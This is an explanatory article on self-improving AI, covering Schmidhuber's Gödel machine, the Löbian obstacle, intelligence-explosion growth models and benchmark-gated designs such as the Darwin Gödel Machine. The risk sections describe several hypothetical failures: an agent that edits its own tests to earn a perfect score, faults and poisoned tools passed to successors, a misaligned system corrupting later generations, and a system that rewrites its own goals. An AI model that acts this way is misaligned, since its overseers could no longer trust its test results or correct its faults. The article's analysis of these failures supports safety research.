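# Gödel machines and self-improving AI: accepting changes, undoing them, and proving improvement across generations

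## How a self-improvement loop works and what can be claimed for it

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes part of itself, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards the change. The idea is decades older than today's language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a design that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 and its successors dropped the proof requirement and accept rewrites based on benchmark scores.

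Most of these newer systems are coding agents, in which a language model wrapped in ordinary software reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. Coding suits self-improvement because an agent that can edit software can edit its own code, and tests quickly show whether an edit works.

People use "self-improvement" to describe results ranging from an agent that has gained one useful tool to a process that keeps speeding itself up. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens in a single round of the loop.

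### One round of the loop

A coding agent that fixes bugs might be able to open files, edit them and run tests, but not search. To find the function behind a bug, it would open files one after another, and it would often run out of steps first. This version, the one now in use, is called the incumbent, and the loop compares any changed version against it.

The loop runs the incumbent on a batch of bugs and saves the logs. A proposer, the part of the loop that writes changes, then reads the logs together with the agent's source code. In many designs the proposer is the agent itself, working on its own code. In many of the failed runs, the agent opened one file after another, so the proposer writes a search tool, a few dozen lines of code that return every place where a given word occurs, and adds a sentence to the agent's instructions about when to use it. The agent with this addition is the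 candidate, which runs but has not yet replaced the incumbent.

The candidate then goes to the acceptance gate, the rule and tests that decide whether to accept it. Suppose the gate tests both versions on the same 50 bugs, and the incumbent fixes 20 while the candidate fixes 24. A gate that accepts any higher score would accept the search tool. A stricter gate would run both versions again, because the same agent rarely scores the same twice and a four-bug difference could easily be luck. Accepting a change that brings no real gain is called a false acceptance, and each round of the loop is another chance to make one.

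The loop stores the old version before switching to the candidate. If the operators later find that the search tool handles very large codebases badly, they can restore the stored copy, which is called a rollback. The candidate becomes the new incumbent, and the next round starts from it. It belongs to generation 1 because one accepted self-change separates it from the first version. Some designs keep an archive of many past versions, any of which can be the parent of a new candidate. The history then branches, and a version's lineage is the chain of parents from the first version down to it.

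*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes much the same cycle as a goal for everyday coding tools, with the condition that independent checks should decide which changes are adopted. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote. An agent that both proposes and accepts its own updates falls into what they call a "self-confirming loop". If the bug-fixing agent could edit the 50 tests as well as its own code, the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to change the tests.

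### What the loop rewrites and what it leaves alone

Ren and colleagues write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$. $\theta$ is the weights of the base model, the numbers that training produced, and $\Sigma$ is the scaffold, which consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. The search tool changes $\Sigma$ and leaves $\theta$ unchanged. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) uses the same notation and keeps $\theta$ fixed for the whole run. Its scaffold is a source-code repository, so a person can read each modification before anyone measures its effect on performance.

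Coding agents that rewrite themselves mostly change the scaffold rather than the model's weights, for practical reasons. Editing a prompt or a tool takes little effort and can be undone in moments, whereas retraining is slow. Ren and colleagues point out that a regression absorbed into the weights is very hard to trace, and that any change to the weights invalidates earlier safety testing. Some loops do retrain the model, and the survey gives them a full branch of its taxonomy.

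*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) compares an agent that can change its scaffold but not its model to a craftsman who can refit his workshop but cannot change his own hands. Better tools let him take on work that used to be beyond him, but they don't make him more dexterous. In the paper's example, an agent writes a script that isolates tests, reuses it in later rounds, and can then make patches that it previously had no way of checking. On this view, scaffold changes widen what the agent can do until it reaches a ceiling set by the frozen model. The paper states plainly that both the widening and the ceiling are assumptions, and it designs an experiment to test them but does not run it. It does cite one result that fits. When Xue and Yang let a model design its own improvement process as it ran, the approach beat the rival pipelines with a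 strong model and lost to them with a middling one.

The outer search procedure usually stays fixed too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026), a coding agent proposed edits to its own scaffold, but the researchers designed the procedure around it: a formula that ranked proposed edits before they ran, an archive of four versions, and a rule for picking the one agent to return at the end. On 100 reserved problems from HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, the agents returned by twelve runs solved 87.0%, against 84.2% when the formula considered only how well the edit's parent had scored. If that difference holds up, it came from a better formula, which the agent played no part in designing.

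The "self" that changes in these systems is only the software around the model. The model stays fixed and edits that software within a procedure that people wrote. Even this is fairly new. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces the development from scaffolds that engineers built by hand to ADAS, which used one agent to invent others that did not improve themselves, and then to SICA, a self-improving coding agent that edited its own codebase with basic file tools. Human help also matters, and Ren and colleagues want every report to state how much there was and what kind.

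### Better at tasks, better at improving, and compounding

Suppose the bug-fixing agent has gone through ten rounds and its score has risen. The most modest claim is that the new version does its tasks better, but even this needs more evidence than the gate's own scores. The gate chose each candidate for scoring well on those 50 bugs, which favors lucky candidates as well as good ones, so the winning score overstates how good the winner is. A fair comparison runs the first and latest versions with the same base model and the same budget, on held-out tests that neither the proposer nor the gate has used. Showing that the new part works is not enough either. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* distinguishes between validating a piece of software, which a passed test does, and showing that an agent has improved, which requires a benefit on later, matched tasks. For example, the search tool may return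 exactly the right lines without helping the agent fix any more bugs.

A bolder claim is that the new version is better at producing improvements. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement this way, as self-improvement that expands the capacity to improve rather than just raising task performance. An agent can get better at tasks without getting better at improving agents. For example, the search tool may help a great deal in a codebase of ten thousand files but not at all in the agent's own code, which might have twelve. Rising benchmark scores, however long they continue, are therefore not enough to support the claim. Testing it requires giving the old and new versions the same starting agent to improve, with the same number of attempts and the same budget, and comparing the agents they produce.

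The strongest claim is that the process compounds, meaning that the gains per unit of effort grow from one generation to the next. An agent that is better at making improvements does not guarantee compounding, because the easy improvements come first. Suppose an agent's score rises from 40% to 50%, then to 55%, then to 57.5%, with equal effort each time. Each version scores higher than its parent and may also be better at making improvements, but if the gains keep halving, the score will never pass 60%. Evidence of compounding requires several generations, a full account of the computation and human work each one took, and a base model that nobody replaced with a stronger one.

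One also needs the right yardstick, and a percentage is a poor one. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give the short proof. Let quality $V$ run from 0 to 1, let $V(z_0)$ be the starting quality, and let $\eta_t$ be the gain in round $t$. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V(z_0),$$

so the gains must shrink toward zero. An agent that starts at 40% has 60 points left to win, whatever is happening to its underlying ability. A curve that flattens on a fixed test is therefore weak evidence against compounding. The same team found that the amount of code changed per commit falls off across 401 real development sessions, and then found the same decline among programmers working before AI tools, which leaves the cause open. A better measure would have no top, or would track the cost of reaching the next of several fixed marks.

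Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how the form of growth depends on the strength of the feedback. If capability $A$ grows at the rate $\dot{A} = kA^p$, then growth is exponential when $p = 1$, slower when $p$ is below 1, and fast enough to become infinite at a finite date when $p$ is above 1. A narrow range of other cases lies between exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite at a finite date. For instance, the rate $A \log A$ produces growth that is eventually faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date.

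The term "recursive self-improvement" does not show which of these claims someone is making. Ord, unlike Yudkowsky, uses it for every case, including those where people do nearly all the work or the gains soon stop. AI companies' reports that their models speed up research on the next ones raise the same difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one prominent self-assessed speed-up as likely too high.

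### Good's explosion and Schmidhuber's algorithms

The earliest claim for self-improvement was also the strongest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later writers date it to 1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean this as a warning. He inferred an explosion from the ability to design a better machine, without considering how much harder each successive design might be, which decides whether the gains compound. Yudkowsky later recast the question as one about growth rates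 and the return a mind gets from reinvesting its abilities in itself.

Schmidhuber's 1987 diploma thesis proposed that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. This is the difference between a better agent and a better improver. In a 2017 presentation, Schmidhuber called the thesis the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI and described Good's contribution as informal remarks. But in the thesis abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, he conceded that his results showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the machines of the day were far too weak. He had also identified a weakness in the best-known earlier attempt, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb. As Ren and colleagues recount the criticism, EURISKO's success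 depended heavily on its user, who served as what would now be called the acceptance gate by judging the output and pruning the bad rules by hand. Schmidhuber's later designs moved that judgement into the machine, first with a 1994 learner that could alter its own learning strategy and then with the Gödel machine.

### Why this bears on catastrophic risk

One worry is that self-improvement could accelerate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, considers a larger loop in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. Base models change in this loop, so the limits of a frozen model don't apply. The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, $r$, which compares the growth in automated research labour with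 the rising difficulty of new discoveries. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below. Estimates from past data put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields, which would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if there were no other bottleneck. During a month-long safety review, AI would then advance as much as it does in ten months at today's pace. Chan and colleagues stress that the data are limited and the models stylised, and they judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion. Scarce computing power, scarce data, tasks that resist automation and training runs of three months or more could all slow the process.

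Ord argues that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks toward zero. Each trip includes testing a change before accepting it, so a test of fixed length rules out such growth, however quickly the improvements increase. Growth well short of that could still be too fast for the people doing the checking, and anyone who wants the loop to run faster has a motive to shorten the test.

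The other worry is that later versions can inherit a fault, however fast or slow the loop runs. For example, the search tool might silently skip files that hold security settings. If none of the 50 bugs involves such a file, the change passes the gate. Every later version then searches with the faulty tool, and the proposer uses it to inspect the agent's own code, where it can hide the files that need attention. Ren and colleagues describe how a one-off attack on an agent can become permanent when the loop commits the poisoned memory or tool as an update. Far more capable systems might introduce faults deliberately. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could corrupt all its successors, and Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of the next ones. A rollback fixes this only if somebody finds the fault and still has a version from before it.

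*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) collects sceptics' objections to the intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, physical and theoretical limits, and the difficulty of evaluating a system more capable than its evaluator. These are all reasons to expect a slower loop, but they are much less reassuring about inherited faults. Successors inherit faults in a slow loop as surely as in a fast one, and the harder a successor is to evaluate, the more easily a fault passes the acceptance check.

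## Accepting a change by proof: the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving, from a written list of assumptions, that making the change now is better than continuing to look for another one. If the assumptions are true, every change it accepts is worth making by the machine's own measure of success. Nobody has reported a full working version. The design is useful mainly as a standard for what a perfect acceptance gate would have to establish.

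The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 built formulas that refer to themselves. He used them to show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Self-reference lets the machine reason about its own code, and this incompleteness limits what it can prove.

### The machine and its axioms

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) begins with an idealised computer that runs for $T$ time steps. At step $t$, the bit string $s(t)$ records everything in the computer's memory, and $Env(t)$ is the state of the outside world. The hardware applies a fixed rule, $s(t) = F(s(t-1), Env(t-1))$. Within the string, $time$ is the clock, $x$ holds inputs from the world, $y$ holds outputs to it, and $p$ is the software now running, the incumbent.

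At the start, $p$ has two parts that run at the same time. One part works on the machine's tasks and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for rewrites of $p$. A rewrite can change either part or the axioms, but not the few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the inputs.

The machine's goal is a utility function. In the standard example this is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

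$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment, which the machine need not know exactly. A bug-fixing agent might receive one point per bug fixed, minus a penalty for computing time. Time spent searching for proofs reduces the machine's reward like any other use of time.

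The axioms, which Schmidhuber labels $\mathcal{A}$, are statements in a formal language inside $p$. They describe:

- the hardware, by stating how each instruction changes the memory (for example, that the pointer to the current instruction moves on by one unless there is a jump)
- the initial contents of the memory, which include $p$'s own code
- the environment, by limiting how it can respond to the machine's outputs
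- the rewards and costs of events, and the utility function that adds them up
- ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and the handling of strings

A program can contain a full description of itself without being circular. Programmers have long written quines, short programs that print their own source code. A quine stores a template of itself as data, along with an instruction to insert the template's text into the template itself.

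The proof searcher tries proof techniques, Schmidhuber's term for small programs that build proofs line by line. A proof technique can affect the current proof only through six instructions. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom. *Apply-rule* draws a valid inference from two earlier lines and adds the result. *Delete-theorem* removes a line to free memory. *Set-switchprog* stores a program, called *switchprog*, that would carry out a candidate rewrite. *State2theorem* reads part of the memory and adds its contents as a fact. *Check* tests whether the last line permits the machine to run *switchprog*. No instruction can add an unsupported line, so nobody has to verify the finished proof.

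*State2theorem* lets a Gödel machine use observations in its proofs. Schmidhuber includes it partly because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs. The machine could therefore run a candidate on a few tasks and use the results as premises. To prove a claim about future tasks, it would still need axioms that connect those tasks to the results.

### The target theorem

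The statement that permits a rewrite is the target theorem. A single bit, the *switchbit*, records the decision, and the theorem compares the utility of the two settings at a time $t_1$:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)].$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, but with this bit set as shown". In words, the theorem is that running *switchprog* at $t_1$ has higher expected utility than leaving the software alone. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking takes time. When a proof appears, *check* confirms that $t_1$ has not passed, sets the bit to 1, waits until the clock passes $t_1$ and hands control to *switchprog*.

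Leaving the bit at 0 keeps the present software running for now, including the proof searcher, which might find a better rewrite a minute later. The right-hand side therefore covers everything that might come from further searching, and the candidate has to beat all of it together.

Suppose a machine has 1,000 tasks to do and has found a rewrite that saves 2 seconds on each, with 100 seconds needed to install it. Switching now gains

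$$2 \times 1{,}000 - 100 = 1{,}900 \text{ seconds}.$$

Suppose that another 1,500 seconds of searching would produce a rewrite that saves 3 seconds per task and takes equally long to install. Waiting for it gains

$$3 \times 1{,}000 - 1{,}500 - 100 = 1{,}400 \text{ seconds}.$$

The machine switches now if it can prove those figures. If the better rewrite were only 900 seconds away, waiting would gain 2,000 seconds, and the machine would keep searching. A gate that accepted any improvement would accept the first rewrite in both cases.

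For simplicity, the example measures utility in seconds saved, assumes that no tasks get done during the search, and treats the search's outcome as certain. If the outcome were uncertain, the machine would compare averages. If the longer search had only an even chance of success, and the machine would install the first rewrite after a failure, waiting would gain 900 seconds on average. The example also leaves out the option of installing both rewrites, which would lose time here because the second would take 1,600 seconds and save only 1,000 more.

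The value of waiting is the hardest figure to prove because it depends on rewrites the machine has not yet found, but an upper bound is enough. If each task initially takes 3 seconds, no rewrite can save more than 3,000 seconds, so the machine only has to prove that a rewrite that good would take more than 1,000 seconds to find. Schmidhuber points out that the machine never needs the exact utilities, only which of the two is higher.

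He also offers a relaxed version of the theorem, with $\geq$ in place of $>$, which permits any rewrite that provably does no harm. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m. and a shop that closes at 8:30. The agent has no time to work out the best route, but it may be easy to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and it can plan the details on the way. Small rewrites like this are often easier to justify than a complete redesign.

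### What global optimality means

Schmidhuber's main result, the global optimality theorem, assumes that the utility function can be written formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under those conditions, whenever the machine runs a *switchprog* after proving the target theorem, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes one short paragraph because the target theorem already contains this comparison, so all the difficulty lies in proving a target theorem.

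A rewrite is "globally" optimal only relative to the proof searcher, the axioms and the utility function, and a change in any of them can change which rewrite is optimal. The optimal rewrite need not be the best program that could exist. A program ten times better doesn't affect the decision if the searcher would need longer than the machine's remaining life to find it. In a world where the only reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the optimal rewrite might delete the proof searcher and end self-improvement.

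The theorem rules out a common failure, in which a loop that always accepts the next small gain reaches a point where every small change makes things worse, although a larger change would help. A Gödel machine avoids this because each switch must have better prospects than continued search. However, if it cannot prove that any rewrite is worthwhile, it keeps its original software forever, and an observer would see the same lack of improvement.

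Consistent axioms don't contradict one another, but they can still describe the computer or the world incorrectly. The machine can then prove that a harmful rewrite is optimal. The theorem's guarantee applies to a real machine only if the axioms are also true.

### Why the design has no rollback

Unlike the loop in the previous section, the Gödel machine has no mechanism for restoring old versions. Its utility function covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof that admits a change already accounts for the change's later consequences, including its effects on future self-changes. For instance, if the new software contains a slower proof searcher, the delay counts against the change before the machine accepts it. Schmidhuber describes this as the collapse of all levels of self-improvement into one. The machine must prove the same theorem whether it is changing its software, its method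 of improving that software, and so on.

The same argument applies to the machine's goals. Schmidhuber considers whether the machine might replace its utility function with a bogus one that gives enormous rewards for doing nothing. It could do so only after proving that the replacement was better by its current utility function, and a machine that stopped working toward its current goals would normally score worse on that function.

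A change can still turn out badly by chance. An experiment may be worth running for what it could reveal, even if the result shows that the old behaviour was best. The machine can then go back to its old code, but this is another rewrite that needs its own proof. A *switchprog* could also save a copy of the old software first, if the machine could prove that the copy was worth the memory. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm instead undid past self-changes that had not led to faster reward.

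All of this holds only if the axioms are true and the hardware works as described. Someone building an approximate version would have good reason to keep backups, because a false axiom could lead the machine to accept a bad change, and the machine might then use the same axiom to evaluate whether to reverse it.

### Unprovable gains, false axioms and slow searches

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some rewrites may be improvements that can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and the machine can't accept them however much computing power it has. By Rice's theorem, a related result, no general procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. On an extreme reading, only trivial improvements could ever be proved.

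Schmidhuber accepts the first limit but rejects the extreme reading of the second. Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a real machine has a limited life and meets a limited number of events. The lack of a general procedure also doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. His example is a machine whose initial learning algorithm is very general but needs an enormous set-up phase before it acts. If the axioms include the fact that pressing a lever always earns the maximum reward, a short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever.

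He adds that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". That is true of proof, but people adopt many changes because they worked in trials. In the previous section's example of a bug-fixing agent, a Gödel machine might well prove that the new search tool returns every line containing a given word. To prove that the tool would lead to more fixed bugs, it would need axioms about which bugs will arrive and how a language model with billions of numerical weights will respond to a new instruction, and nobody has a compact set of true axioms for either.

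The environment axioms need only specify a set $M$ of possible distributions that contains the true distribution $\mu$. A narrow set makes proofs easier but is more likely to exclude $\mu$. For example, if a proof relies on the axiom that next year's bugs will resemble this year's, and customers then move to a new programming language, the proof remains valid but the gain disappears. A wide set is safer, but there may be no proof that holds for every distribution in it.

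A false axiom can also let the machine prove the target theorem for any rewrite, which is much worse than missing a gain. Suppose one axiom is that memory cells never change by themselves, and a stray particle flips one. *State2theorem* could then add a fact that contradicts the axiom, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Schmidhuber recommends treating the hardware as probabilistic, partly for this reason. If the axiom instead gives a cell a 99.9% probability of staying unchanged, observing a flip does not contradict it.

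Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The initial searcher gives each proof technique $w$ a probability $P(w)$ that falls as the technique gets longer. In phase $i$, it runs every technique whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps each. If a technique would find a proof in $f$ steps, the whole search needs at most about $f/P(w)$ steps. Suppose the language has 64 instructions and the right technique is 20 instructions long. Then $P(w) = 64^{-20} = 2^{-120}$, and the bound is about $10^{36}$ times $f$. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps per second would need more than 30 billion years to reach that bound, even if $f$ were 1.

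Schmidhuber calls this search optimal because the factor $1/P(w)$ does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. A search can be optimal in this sense however large its constant factor is, but in practice the size of that factor may determine whether the search finishes. He answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce the factor, whereas earlier universal search methods have fixed search procedures. But the original searcher must find the proof that permits the first rewrite. He suggests giving the machine useful theorems as extra axioms so that it need not rediscover them, but leaves open which theorems to choose.

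### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky wanted something like proof for a more limited purpose than Schmidhuber's, which was to check self-changes that could be catastrophic, such as a change to the code that represents an AI's goals. In the announcement of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle* (2013), he argued that statistical tests are unsuitable for such changes because each test carries its own chance of error. If every change had an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the total risk after 1,000 changes would be about 63%. A proof adds no new risk at each step if its axioms are true. True axioms are at least plausible for changes to code on a computer chip, because chips behave very predictably.

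An agent "tiles" if it builds similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. According to the LessWrong entry *Tiling Agents*, when all the agents share the same axioms, trust means a formal proof that later agents' conclusions will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that if such agents are built in the most straightforward way, Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

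The problem arises when a parent agent, which takes an action only if its axioms $\mathcal{A}$ prove that the action is good, considers building a child that follows the same rule. The parent cannot list everything the child will do, because the child will meet new situations or think faster. So the parent has to reason in general terms that, since the child will take an action $b$ only if $\mathcal{A}$ proves that $b$ is good, any action the child takes will be good.

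The word "therefore" hides an assumption. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$\mathcal{A}$ proves $\varphi$". The parent needs to prove, inside $\mathcal{A}$, that

$$\Box\,\text{good}(b) \rightarrow \text{good}(b)$$

for whatever actions the child may take. This says that if $\mathcal{A}$ proves an action good, it really is good. A person who trusts the axioms would agree at once. Löb's theorem says, however, that $\mathcal{A}$ can prove $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$ only if it can already prove $\varphi$. So if the parent could establish the formula for every action, its axioms would prove that every action was good, including the disastrous ones.

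The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. Adding the axiom "not $\varphi$" gives a larger system that proves that $\mathcal{A}$ does not prove $\varphi$. This is equivalent to proving that adding "not $\varphi$" to $\mathcal{A}$ causes no contradiction, so the larger system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. Since adding "not $\varphi$" to $\mathcal{A}$ leads to a contradiction, $\mathcal{A}$ already proves $\varphi$.

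The obstacle prevents the parent from having general trust in a successor whose actions it cannot foresee, and an agent that wants a smarter successor needs that trust. The parent can still take an action whose effects it can check directly.

It also affects a case that looks easy for the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be simple to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher is useful because it finds good rewrites sooner, so the machine has to get from "$\mathcal{A}$ will prove this rewrite good" to "this rewrite will be good", the step that Löb's theorem restricts. Speeding up the part that works on tasks avoids much of the difficulty, because the gain comes directly from the tasks.

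Schmidhuber's paper treats incompleteness as the loss of some improvements that nobody could prove anyway. It argues that later self-changes won't be destructive because the proof of the first change covers all the later ones. This is correct if such a proof exists, but the Löbian obstacle suggests that one may be hard to find for changes to the proof searcher, where one improvement might make further ones easier to find.

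### Proposed ways round the obstacle

The simplest response is to give the parent stronger axioms than the child. If the parent's axioms include the statement that everything provable from $\mathcal{A}$ is true, the parent can trust a child that uses $\mathcal{A}$. The child can trust its own child only if that child uses axioms weaker than $\mathcal{A}$. An agent that starts with ten such layers of trust can therefore have ten generations of trusted successors, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

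Designers could also add a rule that lets an agent create any successor that keeps the same proof requirement. The agent then wouldn't need the proof that Löb's theorem blocks, but only because the designers have assumed its conclusion. The rule would also prevent any successor from adopting a better system of logic.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical methods can avoid the obstacle, though they described the underlying puzzles as only partly solved. One of their methods leaves the number of remaining layers unspecified, so an agent can prove a successor safe without fixing how many generations will follow. They extended the approach to deterministic environments that the agent only partly knows. For agents that reason with probabilities, they offered what they called a very crude extension.

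Probabilistic reasoning may be the more promising route. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Such an agent can be 99.9% confident that its successor's conclusions are true without proving that they are. But Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties across generations. *Understanding Trust* sketches some basic results of that sort for agents that maximise expected utility. The results use several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations.

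Yudkowsky wrote that for agents with limited computing power "Schmidhuber's swapping criterion is underspecified", and listed this among problems deeper than the Löbian one. He also conceded that his own paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to working out how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power. This doesn't produce a practical chess program, he argued, but a person who can't do even that has misunderstood the game. In the discussion below the announcement, a critic replied that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them would probably prove irrelevant. This objection is weaker against the Löbian obstacle than against most results, because the obstacle applies to any agent that requires proof in a fixed system before it will trust a successor. It doesn't apply to today's coding agents, which require no such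 proof.

### Attempts to build one, and judging by effect instead

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote a 2011 paper on possible implementations of the Gödel machine and a 2012 chapter on the difficulties of writing a program that can inspect and rewrite all of its own code. Both cover design rather than results from a finished machine. The Gödel machine is still "notoriously difficult to implement", Zhang, Yuan and Zhang write in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). They list the Huxley Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, among the practical systems that do without proof.

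Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also co-authored *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), which presents a design based on very different assumptions. The team wanted controllers for robots and power grids that would keep learning after leaving the laboratory. Such a system never has enough knowledge, computing power or time, and it sees only part of a changing environment, so they concluded that it can be expected to do its best but not to behave optimally. The system starts from a small amount of human-written code, continually adds components based on its experience, and discounts those that perform poorly. A prototype observed people and learned to hold real-time conversations with them, using speech and other signals.

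On this approach, a change counts as an improvement because of its observed effects, so the system does not need a complete and correct set of axioms about the world. Nivel and colleagues even require the system to cope with inconsistent knowledge, which could lead a Gödel machine to accept any change. However, a component can do well by luck or contain a fault that has not yet caused trouble, and no one can tell this from its record so far.

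The two designs also protect goals differently. The Gödel machine may rewrite its utility function if it can prove that the rewrite is better according to the current one. Nivel and colleagues bar their system from rewriting the part that manages its motivations, because such a rewrite could let it break its designers' constraints. A system that accepts changes based on their observed effects needs some such barrier, since a change to its goals could also change which effects it counts as good.

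### Language models and the Gödel machine

Zhang and colleagues connect the Gödel machine to language models through introspection, by which they mean a program's ability to simulate its own operation. They were inspired by John von Neumann, who argued in the 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that a similar threshold separates systems that can keep improving themselves from those whose progress stalls, and that introspection marks this threshold.

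Their construction uses a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene. For any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves the same before and after the transformation. Zhang and colleagues choose a transformation with three parts: $f_T$ simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, $V$ evaluates the result, and $M$ modifies the program's code. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program $\omega$ that applies all three to its own code:

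$$\varphi_\omega \simeq \varphi_{M(V(f_T(\omega)))},$$

where $\varphi_\omega$ is the function that $\omega$ computes and $\simeq$ means that two programs give the same output for every input.

To connect this to the Gödel machine, they replace the general evaluator with one that accepts a change only after finding a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifier with a proof searcher. They prove that the resulting program and a Gödel machine make the same sequence of rewrites and behave identically between rewrites. The optimality theorem therefore applies to this program too, under the same assumptions of consistent axioms and a formal utility function. The equivalence holds largely by construction, since the new evaluator applies the Gödel machine's own test. It does not make target theorems easier to prove.

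The paper also proves that an introspective program of the right form can reach any program through some sequence of self-changes. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows that a path to a better program exists, but not that the system would take it. Another result uses Rice's theorem to show that no evaluator can decide in every case whether a successor will meet a performance target. Because a program of this kind can in principle rewrite all of its own code, no safety rule inside that code is permanent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a rule that must never change has to be stored outside the program, where the program has no permission to write.

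They avoid the Löbian obstacle by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over the next $T$ steps, and they acknowledge that such a program gives up global optimality. The version that inherits Schmidhuber's optimality theorem requires full proofs, so it still faces the obstacle. They do not show that one program can both avoid the obstacle and inherit the theorem.

The paper establishes less about actual language models. It reviews studies of whether models can describe their abilities, predict their own behaviour and detect their own errors, and finds partial and unreliable successes that it calls "quasi-introspection". One of several reasons it suggests is that a model has no established access to its own weights, which are also far too large to fit in the text it can read at once. Zhang and colleagues base their view that current models fall below the threshold on how those models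 are built, and say that Kleene's theorem alone does not imply it.

They do prove that introspective structure is necessary for finite programs that can deliberately rewrite any part of themselves and that receive none of their own code from outside. The bug-fixing agent is not in this class, because it reads its source code from files that the operating system supplies and cannot rewrite the language model it uses. It can therefore add a search tool without simulating itself, and the theorem does not limit how far such an agent can improve.

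## Accepting a change by benchmark score: the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with test results. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice that a change to an agent will help, because the effect depends on the model and the task. A tool for running tests may help in one setup and confuse the agent in another. Their system tries each change on benchmark tasks and keeps the changed versions in an archive. Several groups have built on this design, mostly by changing how the system chooses which version to modify or what it reads before writing an edit.

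### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

A run starts from one deliberately simple agent. It has a tool that runs shell commands and another that displays or overwrites whole files. Its base model never changes.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent. If version $i$ solves a share $\alpha_i$ of its test tasks and has $n_i$ children that can still edit code, its weight is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n_i}.$$

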